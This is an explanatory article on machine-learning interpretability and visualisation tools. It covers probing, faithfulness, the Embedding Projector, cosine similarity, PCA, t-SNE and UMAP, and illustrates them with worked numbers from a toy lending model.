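# Visualisation and interpretability tools for machine learning models: the Embedding Projector, Distill and the limits of what they explain

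## What a model learns and what it means to inspect it

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by repeatedly correcting them against a body of examples. A modern neural network has so many weights that a person would learn almost nothing by reading them one at a time. Inspection tools turn the numbers inside a trained model into plots, images, lists or diagrams that people can examine. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Google web application of that name, which draws a model's internal vectors as points in two or three dimensions so that users can explore neighbours and directions among them. Distill was an online scientific journal, active from 2016 to 2021, devoted to clear explanations of machine learning and known for its interactive diagrams.

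### One applicant, two activations

Take an invented lender whose model receives three facts about each applicant: income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and the number of missed payments in the past year. These are the input variables, the columns of the lender's data table. Between them and the output sits a layer of two units. Each unit multiplies the input variables by its own weights and adds the results, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

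unit 1 = max(0, 0.5 × income − 0.5 × debt − 0.5 × missed payments)

unit 2 = max(0, −0.25 × income + 1.0 × debt + 0.5 × missed payments)

An activation is the value of one unit for a given input. The last step combines the two activations into a score, 1.2 × unit 1 − 1.0 × unit 2. A standard S-shaped function then converts the score into an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone above 60%.

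| Applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 67% |
| B | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 69% |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 12% |
| D | 7.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 67% |

A's two activations, written in order as (1.00, 0.50), form a vector. This vector is the model's representation of A, the numbers it computes internally for that input. The vector is an embedding once someone treats it as a point in space, so that they can measure distances and directions. (Smilkov and colleagues use "embedding" for the map from inputs to points; common usage covers the points as well.) Two units give a plane, and a layer of *d* units gives a *d*-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls activation space.

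A and B differ on all three input variables, yet their points are only 0.07 apart, while C is 1.8 away from A. Training tends to produce this kind of arrangement. The last step uses only the two activations, so when the training examples give the same answer for two different inputs, moving their points together is an easy way to reduce the error. *DirectProbe* (2021) provides some indirect evidence of this tendency in language models, linking larger distances between the regions that hold differently labelled inputs to easier learning from the representation.

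This is only a tendency, though. D gets the same score as A even though its point is 1.6 away from A's, almost as far as C's. The last step depends on a single combination of the two activations, which is the same for D and A. Inputs whose points are very close together will get similar outputs from this model, but inputs whose points are far apart can too.

Large models do the same arithmetic with longer vectors and many more layers. In a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, each position in the text has a running vector to which every layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

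vector after layer = vector before layer + attention output + MLP output

where attention moves information between positions and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms it at each position. A word therefore has a different representation at every layer, and someone inspecting the model has to choose which one to look at.

### Why a coordinate is not a column

In the lender's data table, the debt column means debt in every row. Smilkov and colleagues point out that older software for exploring data with many dimensions assumed that each dimension had a meaning, such as a person's age or the expression level of a gene. The axes of an embedding typically have no such meaning. Unit 2 shows the difficulty, because it rises with debt and missed payments and falls with income, and no ordinary word names that mixture.

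People would like to find features, which are properties of the input that a unit, or a direction in the space, responds to. Features often do not correspond to single units, for two reasons.

Rotating a layer's vectors can change what each unit responds to without losing information. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw a layer with two features along its two axes, then rotate the vectors by 45 degrees. An input with the first feature at strength 2 and the second at 0 changes from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41). Each unit now responds to both features, but rotating the vectors back restores the original. If the next layer's weights rotate by the same angle, the outputs stay the same.

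How strongly training favours one orientation over another depends on the layer. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), for layers that only multiply and add, a model should work the same under any rotation, apart from quirks of the training procedure, so there is little reason for the axes to mean anything. The lender's two units are different because the cut-off at zero applies to each number separately, which gives the axes a special role. Even there, features can align with units but need not, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

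The other reason is that a layer with more features than units cannot give each feature its own unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks get round this limit through superposition, which means storing features along directions that are almost at right angles. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with one unit and two features. The unit takes the value 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. The scheme fails when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature independently appears in 5% of inputs, this happens in one input in 400, so one unit can represent two features quite reliably if both are rare.

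A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names, depending on context. Anyone who labelled it "cities" after looking at a few inputs would often be wrong. Researchers are therefore interested in directions that span many neurons.

### Encoded and used

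Suppose the lender builds a larger model and adds the applicant's postcode to the form. An auditor worries that the model is scoring people lower because of where they live. She trains a probe, a small classifier that guesses the postcode area from the model's internal vectors. The probe is right for 80% of applicants, while always guessing the most common area would be right for 10%. She then removes each vector's component along the directions the probe relies on and runs the rest of the model as before. No decisions change across 10,000 past applications.

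A representation encodes information if someone can read the information from it, and the model uses that information if changing it in the representation changes the output. In this case the representation encodes the postcode but, as far as the auditor's test shows, the model does not use it. The small model shows how that can happen. Moving from A to D adds 1.0 to unit 1 and 1.2 to unit 2, which changes the score by 1.2 × 1.0 − 1.0 × 1.2, or zero. If a postcode were stored along that direction, a probe could easily read it, but the score would not depend on it.

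Real models behave this way too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still predict the tense of new sentences from one such network with 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and it did no better on a network trained on an ordinary sample of the same size. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random word vectors instead, probe accuracy on an ordinarily trained network of the same design fell from 82% to 61%.

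A probe can show that a model contains some information, and deleting that information tests whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. When they deleted that information, BERT's word prediction accuracy rose by a fifth of a percentage point, remaining at 94%. Across the six grammatical properties and labels they studied, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deletion harmed word prediction.

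The phrase result needs some care because it comes from a setting in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the team hid the word, deleting the start-of-phrase information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and deleting the end-of-phrase information lowered it by 1.5. These losses were small, but larger than those from deleting random directions. The deletion technique was also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the six experiments and found that in two of them, removing the same number of random directions hurt BERT's performance more than removing the targeted ones. With a more precise technique, deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94% to 65%, while an equal number of random deletions barely changed it, which is good evidence that BERT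 uses parts of speech. The paper did not repeat the phrase-boundary tests, for which the data were unavailable.

An unchanged output also does not prove that information is unused. Barez and colleagues point out that a second copy elsewhere in the representation, or another route through the network, may preserve the behaviour. The auditor's 10,000 unchanged decisions are evidence in the lender's favour, but they do not prove that the model ignores postcode. Income and debt may differ between postcode areas, and her deletion does not change those inputs.

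Probes are somewhat more convincing as evidence for a weaker claim. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account, takes a successful probe as a sign that the rest of the system could use the information. That seems fair, but auditors usually care about whether the system does use it, which is a separate question.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The small model refused C, who has debt and one missed payment on record, and put C's probability of repayment at 12%. Removing the debt raises that probability to 65%, and the lender approves. Removing only the missed payment raises it to 18%, and the lender still refuses. Yet C would probably accept the explanation "You were refused because of a missed payment", since it sounds right.

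Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Barez and colleagues contrast it with plausibility, which only requires that an explanation seem reasonable to people. Plausibility is much easier to achieve, since a reader can judge it without inspecting the model. Shi and colleagues put faithfulness at the top of a six-level scale of claims about features, with "encoded" at the bottom. To reach the top, an account has to predict how the model's internal workings and behaviour will respond to changes that nobody used to construct the account, and the missed-payment story fails at the first such change.

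### Three questions and three audiences

Someone using an inspection tool may want to know what the model has learned in general, why it gave this particular output, or whether the decision was justified. These questions can have different answers even in a model with two units. In general, both units affect the lender's decisions, but for C, unit 1 is at zero, so the whole refusal comes through unit 2. Barez and colleagues divide research on the internals of language models in a similar way, separating studies that look for the components behind a capability, tested over a whole set of prompts, from studies that trace how a model reached its output on a single prompt.

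Justifying a decision is different from explaining how the model computed it. Even a perfectly faithful account of the computation would not settle whether the missed payment was really C's or belonged to someone with the same name, whether 60% is a defensible threshold, or whether a lender should count a missed payment for a year. The account could supply evidence, for instance by showing that the decision depended on a figure that C can prove wrong, but the standard for judging the decision has to come from law, policy or ethics.

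Developers mostly ask about the model in general, because they can change it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a Distill article, lists the usual motives: confidence about how a network will behave in the real world, detection of bias, and scientific curiosity. When Smilkov and colleagues informally interviewed engineers and researchers at Google, many wanted to look at the nearest neighbours of a given point. Seeing related items close together helped them trust the algorithm. If the neighbours look wrong, a developer can return to the data and retrain the model.

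Regulators and auditors want to check whether a model complies with a rule, usually across many people at once, and to reach a finding that the company would have trouble disputing. They need to distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses, because evidence that it encodes people's postcodes is easily mistaken for evidence that it discriminates by postcode. Examining internal mechanisms also requires access to activations and the ability to alter them, and Barez and colleagues note that outsiders often have neither.

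An affected person is someone about whom an automated system makes, or helps to make, a decision. C has one refusal, no access to the model and perhaps limited time to respond. C wants to know whether the lender had the facts right, whether the refusal is worth contesting, and what would have to change before applying again. The law determines how much of this the lender must provide. Even a faithful map of every applicant's embedding would be of little use to C. Smilkov and colleagues designed the Embedding Projector around the tasks of machine learning developers and researchers, not people like C.

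## The Embedding Projector: neighbours and directions among learned vectors

Google released the Embedding Projector in December 2016, both as part of TensorFlow, its software for building machine learning models, and as a website that required no installation. In its announcement, *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (2016), Google said it hoped the tool would help researchers and also "enable anyone to better understand how ML algorithms interpret data". But Smilkov and colleagues based the design on informal interviews inside Google and on how people there used existing internal tools. They do not report how many people they interviewed.

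Three tasks came up repeatedly. People wanted to explore the neighbourhood of a single point, see the overall shape of the data and any large clusters, and find meaningful directions. To explore a neighbourhood, an engineer with an embedding of songs might check that "Stairway to Heaven" is near "Whole Lotta Love" and not near "Let It Go". Earlier research had found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a roughly "female" direction among word embeddings, but Smilkov and colleagues knew of no tool that helped people look for other such directions.

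The screen has three panels. The data panel on the left lets users choose which label or category to print beside each point and which to show as colour. The middle panel shows a two- or three-dimensional plot that users can rotate and zoom. The inspector panel on the right has a search box and lists the selected point's nearest neighbours. Users can also isolate a group of points, redraw the plot for that group alone, and save a view for colleagues to open.

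The Projector works from a table of labelled vectors and does not need the model that produced them. This makes it easy to use with almost anything, but users cannot run the model in it to see what happens.

### What counts as near

Clicking on a point lists its nearest neighbours with their distances and highlights them in the plot. The tool measures these distances across all dimensions of the original space, but the plot shows only two or three, so the highlighted neighbours may be scattered across the screen. When that happens, the plot has separated points that are close together in the embedding, and the list is more reliable.

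The list still depends on how one measures distance. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract one vector from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cosine similarity = (x · y) / (length of x × length of y)

Here x · y is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so two vectors pointing the same way have a cosine distance of 0.

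The lender's two-unit model shows how the measures can conflict. Applicant A had the activations (1.00, 0.50) and a 67% estimated probability of repayment. A new applicant, E, has an income of 10.0, debt of 4.0 and no missed payments, which gives activations exactly three times A's.

| Applicant | Activations | Euclidean distance from A | Cosine distance from A | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
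| C | (0.00, 2.00) | 1.80 | 0.55 | 12% |
| E | (3.00, 1.50) | 2.24 | 0.00 | 89% |

A's nearer neighbour by Euclidean distance is C, whom the lender refused. The nearer neighbour by cosine distance is E, and that measure treats A and E as identical even though the model rates E well above A. Both lists are correct, but the two distances measure different things, and neither is the same as the model's score.

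This conflict disappears when every vector has length 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2(x · y), which is twice their cosine distance, so both measures rank the neighbours in the same order. Many text embedding models produce vectors of length 1.

### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

Three researchers at Netflix, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), raise a more serious objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied simple recommender systems, which give every user and every film a vector and predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of the two vectors.

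Two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. A user at (2, 1) gets predicted scores of 3 and 1 for them. Dividing every film's second coordinate by 10 and multiplying every user's by 10 moves the films to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the user to (2, 10). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.98. An engineer looking at neighbour lists would see two unrelated films in one version of the model and near-duplicates in the other, although both versions make the same recommendations to everyone.

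Whether this can happen depends on how the model is trained. Training usually includes a penalty that discourages large numbers. If the penalty applies to the users' and films' numbers separately, it fixes the scale, but if it applies only to the product of the user and film vectors, rescaling does not affect it and the final scale is arbitrary. In the worst case that Steck and colleagues derived, with as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling makes the similarity between every pair of different items exactly zero. In their simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known clusters, equally accurate versions of one model produced very different similarities between items. Fixing the scale makes the similarities unique, but Steck and colleagues left open whether those similarities are the best ones.

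Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but disputes how widely the warning applies. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the coordinates generally cannot be rescaled freely, because rescaling one would change the lengths. (The proof overlooks special cases in which stretching one axis and shrinking another leaves a few particular vectors at length 1, but a large and varied set of vectors would rule these out.) Setting the lengths to 1 after training does not help, because the accidental scale has already changed the angles. Bouhsine concedes that the warning holds for recommenders trained on dot products and for any other model whose training did not constrain the lengths.

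The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Steck and colleagues had attributed the problem to training, not to cosine similarity itself, and they proposed training for cosine similarity as one remedy. They expected deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but did not test any.

Some evidence on larger models comes from the preprint *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), which tested how well 19 similarity measures reproduced the labels in seven datasets of sentence pairs, using 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In ten of the models, no single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance, and the best alternative improved on cosine similarity by a negligible 0.001 in rank correlation. In the other nine, where the variance was more concentrated, the best alternative gained 0.055 on average. Measures that compare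 the rank order of the coordinates did well on these nine because a few huge coordinates cannot dominate them.

One of those nine models, E5-Mistral, had been trained for cosine similarity, so Bouhsine's remedy does not guarantee that cosine similarity will be the best measure. Still, Parupudi found no better measure for most of the models built to compare sentences. Someone using a neighbour list should find out how the model was trained and check whether the same neighbours appear under another distance. An auditor should be especially careful if the neighbours change.

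### Principal component analysis, step by step

To draw a plot, the Projector has to reduce hundreds of dimensions to two or three. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the directions along which the points vary most. Four points in three dimensions illustrate the method: (1, 0, 2), (3, 0, 2), (1, 4, 2) and (3, 4, 2).

1. Subtract the average point, (2, 2, 2), from each of them. This leaves (−1, −2, 0), (1, −2, 0), (−1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 0).
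2. Find the direction with the greatest variance, meaning the largest average squared distance from the centre. Here it is the second coordinate, with a variance of 4.
3. Among the directions at right angles to that one, find the direction with the greatest variance, and repeat until no dimensions remain. The first coordinate comes next, with a variance of 1, and then the third, with a variance of 0.
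4. Choose two or three of these directions, called principal components, and plot each point by its position along them.

In real data, each component usually combines many coordinates. Software finds the components by building the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together, and calculating its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the variance along that component.

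The first component in the example accounts for 4 / (4 + 1 + 0), or 80%, of the variance and the second for the other 20%, so a plot of both shows all of it. The Projector computes the first ten components and lets users plot any two or three. If the chosen three hold 30% of the variance, the other 70% lies in directions that the plot does not show, and two points that overlap on the screen may be far apart. *dtour* (2026), which introduces a newer tool, notes that any single flat view hides all the structure at right angles to it.

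A high percentage of variance can mislead people too. If the third coordinates of the four points were changed to 2.1, 1.9, 1.9 and 2.1, the first two components would hold 99.8% of the variance and the plot would seem nearly perfect. But if the model's next layer responded only to the third coordinate, the plot would leave out the only coordinate that affects the output. Google's announcement described PCA as revealing "the most influential dimensions in the data". That is true only if "influential" means having the most variance, because PCA uses no information about what the model does with the vectors.

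### A custom axis in numbers

PCA computes its directions from the data alone, but the Projector also lets the user define a custom axis. The user types two search terms, and the Projector finds the points whose labels match each one, averages each set to get its centre, or centroid, and draws the axis from one centroid to the other.

Let the first two points from the PCA example, (1, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 2), be group A, and the other two, (1, 4, 2) and (3, 4, 2), be group B. The centroids are (2, 0, 2) and (2, 4, 2), and the difference between them is (0, 4, 0). For any point p, its position along the axis is

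position = ((p − centroid of A) · difference) / (difference · difference)

which gives 0 at group A's centroid and 1 at group B's. For the point (5, 3, 1), subtracting the centroid of A leaves (3, 3, −1). The dot product with (0, 4, 0) is 12, and 12 / 16 is 0.75, so the point lies three quarters of the way from A to B. For (−5, 3, 9), the subtraction leaves (−7, 3, 7), the dot product is again 12 and the position is again 0.75.

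These two points are about 12.8 units apart, more than three times the distance between the centroids. The second point is about 10 units from the centroid of B, so it would be odd to describe it as mostly like group B. The axis measures one property and discards everything else. This is useful for comparing points on that property alone, but points that line up on a custom axis need not be similar. Users can check their similarity in the neighbour list.

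Smilkov and colleagues tried custom axes on short phrases from emails and found what they called a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in full stops and those ending in exclamation marks. Google's announcement showed the 100 nearest neighbours of "See attachments." spread along an axis from "yeah" to "yes" and suggested that such directions could capture the difference between casual and formal tone.

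### From separating two groups to using a concept

The lender's auditor might load vectors from the larger model into the Projector and build an axis from ten applicants in one town to ten in another. Even if the two groups separated perfectly, that would not by itself show that the model takes account of where people live.

The separation alone is very weak evidence. If the vectors have 300 dimensions that vary independently and about equally, she could split any twenty applicants into two groups of ten at random and nearly always get a perfect separation. Each applicant's own vector makes up a tenth of one centroid, which tilts the axis towards that applicant, and with so many dimensions this tilt outweighs the chance similarities to everyone else. To rule this out, she needs to test the axis on applicants whose vectors weren't used to build it. These new applicants should also separate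 by town if the axis reflects a real difference between the towns, but will land on it at random if it came from a random split.

Even if they do, the towns may also differ in average income and debt, and the axis combines every average difference between the two groups, whatever the user calls it. Similarly, "yes" and "yeah" differ in tone, but also in length and in the kinds of message where people write them. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing applicants with similar incomes and debts from both towns, and by checking whether a second pair of towns gives a similar direction.

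Even then, she would have shown only that the model encodes the town. An axis from applicant A to applicant D would separate those two just as well, but the small model's score does not depend on that direction. To test whether the model uses the town axis, she would have to change the vectors and run the rest of the model, which the Projector cannot do.

The results of such tests can also be hard to interpret. When Parupudi removed the few dominant directions from the models with concentrated variance, cosine similarity recovered most of its accuracy, which suggests that those directions had caused the loss. Parupudi adds that removing them also deletes whatever else lies along them. Removing the auditor's town axis would likewise delete anything else that lies along it.

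So the Projector is useful for forming hypotheses about what a model has learned, but poorly suited to confirming them. Smilkov and colleagues seem to have recognised this limitation, since their proposed future work included having the computer generate and test hypotheses.

### The Projector today

Google still distributes the Projector but appears to do little beyond keeping it compatible with other software. The team behind it has joined a larger research group, and its old web page, Google's *Big Picture Group*, carries a notice that nobody maintains the site. The page lists the Projector's code as part of TensorBoard, the inspection software that accompanies TensorFlow. TensorBoard's *Releases* lists several improvements to the Projector in version 2.14. The newest full release on the package's download page, Google's *TensorBoard lets you watch Tensors Flow*, is version 2.20, from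 July 2025, and its notes, in NewReleases' *TensorBoard 2.20.0*, list only compatibility changes. *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) announced the next version of TensorFlow in March 2026, but a matching TensorBoard release does not seem to have followed.

Nobody knows how much the Projector improves people's understanding of their models. Smilkov and colleagues reported no controlled test comparing users with non-users, and their punctuation example is an anecdote. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a 2025 review, describes user studies of plots like the Projector's as relatively rare.

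*Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) reports interviews, averaging 53 minutes, with nine people who worked with embeddings. Several relied heavily on neighbour lists, and one called them the most important tool. Others, who had larger models and datasets, found the lists too time-consuming for anything but demonstrations. All nine had used nonlinear plots such as t-SNE or UMAP, but many distrusted them. One said that t-SNE was useful mainly when the model had already learned what the researcher wanted, because otherwise the researcher couldn't interpret the plot. Two had studied directions in the embedding space, such as the one from "man" to "woman".

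### What later tools add

Smilkov and colleagues also hoped to let users compare two embeddings, for instance from successive versions of a model. Emblaze does this for several embeddings of the same items. It moves each point from its position in one plot to its position in another and draws a trail behind it. The trails are strongest for points whose neighbours in the original space have changed most. If a point keeps 30 of its 100 nearest neighbours, its trail has a strength of 0.7.

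One Emblaze user plotted an embedding of 1,500 mammogram patches five times, each from a different random starting position. A patch labelled as a lesion appeared among the normal tissue in four of the five plots, and the user concluded that the label was probably wrong. This was a useful finding that a single plot might have hidden. But Sivaraman and colleagues tested Emblaze with only three experts and acknowledge that they had no baseline to compare it with.

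Other developers worked on scale. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser from Apple that can smoothly display 4 million points on a laptop. The browser links the plot to charts of other information about each item, so someone exploring 200,000 wine reviews can show only French wines above a certain rating. It also finds and labels clusters automatically. The clustering uses the density of points in the two-dimensional plot, not distances in the original space, so the software may label a false cluster created by the plot as if it were real. Ren and colleagues had not yet run a user study, and their tool had no side-by-side view for comparing embeddings.

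*dtour* addresses the limits of a single view by animating a sequence of views. Users can move smoothly from a plot of the first and second principal components to one of the second and third, and so on, while following particular points. The paper uses this to check clusters in a UMAP plot of 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains. One cell type formed two distant clusters in the UMAP plot but stayed together throughout a tour of the first eight principal components, so the paper treats the split as an artefact of UMAP.

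This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. If the gap between two clusters is spread evenly across eight components, a plot of any two shows it at only half its true size, and the scatter within each cluster could easily hide it. Measuring distances between the cells in all eight components would be a more direct check.

It can also be hard to work out what the points in a cluster have in common. *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) lets users draw a loop around a group of points and ask a language model, GPT-5-mini, to describe how the group differs from the rest. The researchers compared giving the model summary statistics, a 20% sample of the rows, or the full data, using four ordinary data tables. Summary statistics worked best. For one cluster of bank customers, the model given statistics correctly reported an average balance of €781, against €1,612 for everyone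 else. When given the sample, it left the balance out of one description, though this was one of the clearest differences. For two of the four tables, the full data were too long for the model.

The method depends on columns with meaningful names, such as balance or age. For a learned embedding, a language model would have to work from the labels or the original texts and images instead. It would then describe the items in the cluster but not the computation that put them there. *InfoCIR* (2026) similarly criticises most embedding browsers for taking no account of the model or its task.

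Descriptions can also make a cluster seem more coherent than it is. Buchmüller and colleagues selected one cluster from a table of penguin measurements that contained several species. The language model's descriptions mentioned broad variability in the group but did not identify the mixture of species with any of the three kinds of input. The researchers did not test whether the novices they designed the tool for would notice the mixture.

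## What two-dimensional plots keep and lose

Drawing most high-dimensional data on a flat surface changes some of the distances between points, whatever method is used. For example, in three dimensions, four points can all be 1 unit apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. On paper, three of them can form an equilateral triangle with sides of 1, but no position for the fourth is 1 unit from all three corners. Only the centre of the triangle is equally far from all three, and it is about 0.58 units from each.

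The best compromise is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. No arrangement does better, because any four points on a plane include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least 1.41 times as long as the shorter of the other two sides.

The problem gets worse as dimensions are added. A 300-dimensional space can hold 301 points that are all the same distance apart, while a flat plot can hold only three. A plot of those 301 points would show some pairs close together and others far apart, and all of these differences would come from the plotting method.

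Every projection loses some information. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance and drops the others. t-SNE and UMAP preserve information about which points are near neighbours but lose most of the information about longer distances. Many of the people interviewed for Emblaze distrusted these two methods.

### How t-SNE works

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023), a reworked edition of their article, describes it as giving each data point a location in a two- or three-dimensional map. The method turns distances into similarities in both the original space and the plot, then moves the plotted points to make the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible.

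In the original space, the similarity of point j to point i is

p(j given i) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) / (the sum of the same expression over all points other than i)

where d is the distance from i to j and σ is the width of a bell-shaped Gaussian curve centred on i. Dividing by the sum makes the similarities for each point add up to 1. For a point with only three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 4, a width of 1 gives these values:

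| Distance | exp(−d² / 2) | Similarity | Similarity if the third neighbour moves to distance 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6065 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.1353 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | almost exactly 0 |

Doubling the third neighbour's distance from 4 to 8 changes the other two similarities by less than 0.001, so t-SNE treats the two distances as about equally far away.

Users don't set the width themselves. They choose a perplexity, which is roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have, and the software finds a width for each point that produces it. The definition is

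perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over the point's neighbours)

Three similarities of 1/3 each would give a perplexity of 3. In the example, H is 0.69 and the perplexity is about 1.6, because the nearest neighbour has most of the similarity and the third has almost none. Setting the perplexity to 2 would give a width of about 1.4. Van der Maaten and Hinton gave 5 to 50 as the typical range for perplexity.

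Choosing a separate width for each point removes information about scale. If the three neighbours were at distances 10, 20 and 40, a width of 10 would give the same similarities as before. The rest of the method therefore treats points in sparse and dense regions alike.

The similarity of j to i usually differs from that of i to j, so t-SNE adds the two and divides by twice the number of points. This gives a single value p for each pair, and the values over all ordered pairs add up to 1. In the plot, the similarity of a pair is

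q = 1 / (1 + plot distance²), divided by the sum of this expression over all ordered pairs

This is a Student-t curve, which falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at long distances, so it spreads points out. If the nearest neighbour in the example sits 1 unit away in the plot, the second neighbour would have to be 2.8 units away and the third about 60 to reproduce the ratios between the three Gaussian similarities. Their original distances were 2 and 4.

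Finally, t-SNE minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

loss = the sum of p × log(p / q) over all pairs

A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, two close neighbours that the plot has separated, adds 0.23 to the loss. A pair with p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, which the plot has put too close together, adds −0.002. The second mistake increases the loss only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and similarity given to one pair is unavailable to others. So t-SNE strongly penalises separating neighbours, while the exact distance between two distant points has very little effect on where they end up. In the example, the third neighbour would probably land well short of 60 units away, since its similarity of 0.0005 gives it almost no weight.

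The software starts with an initial layout, which may be random, and repeatedly moves the points slightly to reduce the loss. Different initial layouts can lead to different final plots.

### Clear clusters from weakly separated data

Adding the same amount to every squared distance also leaves the similarities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division. The squared distances in the example are 1, 4 and 16. Adding 100 to each makes the three neighbours almost equally far away, at distances of 10.05, 10.20 and 10.77, but a width of 1 still produces similarities of 0.817, 0.182 and 0.0005.

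Real data could have such distances. If each point gets its own extra dimension, where its value is 7.07 and every other point's value is 0, the squared distance between any two points rises by 100. t-SNE would draw exactly the same plot for the new data if it started from the same layout.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could have come from data whose clusters are strongly separated or only separated by an arbitrarily small amount. In one example, the plot shows two obvious clusters although the original distances between points were nearly uniform. The paper also describes an attack that disrupts the clusters in a plot by moving as few as one point.

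Earlier theorems cited in the paper show that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters if the data contain them. So if a plot shows no clusters, that is some evidence that the data have no strong ones, at least when the settings are suitable. But a clear cluster in the plot is not evidence of strong separation in the data.

The same property can also help t-SNE bring out groups that noise would otherwise hide, because independent noise in hundreds of dimensions adds roughly equal amounts to all the squared distances. Such groups may be real and worth knowing about, but the viewer can't judge from the gap between them how different they are.

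### The Distill experiments

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a Distill article with interactive plots, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on small synthetic data sets. Because they had created the data, they could compare each plot with the true arrangement.

"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" describes a test with two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other. The clusters came out about the same size in the plots, as expected from a method that adjusts its kernel width for each point. The article concludes that the relative sizes of clusters in a t-SNE plot carry no information.

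Another test used three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 reproduced the arrangement well, while lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. When the clusters had 200 points each, none of the perplexities the researchers tried gave a good result. Real data sets usually contain clusters of different sizes, so a single perplexity may not work for all of them. Someone who doesn't already know the true arrangement can't tell from the plots which one is right.

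The test with random noise is probably the most important for anyone looking for hidden groups. The researchers drew 500 points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, so the data had no clusters. At a perplexity of 2, the plot still showed dramatic clumps. At 30, the points were spread suspiciously evenly, but the article defends this plot as more accurate than any linear projection, because the points in such a cloud lie close to the surface of a sphere with roughly equal spaces between them.

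Some shapes were misleading at one perplexity and reasonable at another. When a tight group of 75 points lay inside a much looser group of 75, a perplexity of 30 correctly showed one group inside the other, but made the inner group far too large. At 50, the outer group became a ring, which a reader could mistake for a real loop in the data. For points along a knotted loop, five runs at a perplexity of 2 gave two unbroken circles and three layouts with false breaks. Five runs at 50 all gave the same picture, apart from rotation and reflection.

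Repeating a plot is therefore a good way to find errors that vary between runs, like the breaks in the knot. It doesn't show that the equalised cluster sizes are an error, because the method's design produces them every time.

### UMAP and its actual loss

UMAP, or Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection, dates from 2018. It begins with a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. Each link from a point i to a neighbour j gets a similarity:

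similarity = exp(−(distance to j − distance to i's nearest neighbour) / σ)

Points that aren't among the k nearest get a similarity of 0. The software chooses σ separately for each point so that its similarities add up to log₂ k. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the similarities must add up to 1.585, so they are 1, 0.48 and 0.11. If the similarity between two points is x in one direction and y in the other, UMAP combines them as x + y − xy.

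In the plot, similarity falls smoothly with distance, much as in t-SNE. Writing μ for a pair's similarity in the original space and ν for its similarity in the plot, the published loss for that pair is, up to a constant factor,

−μ log ν − (1 − μ) log(1 − ν)

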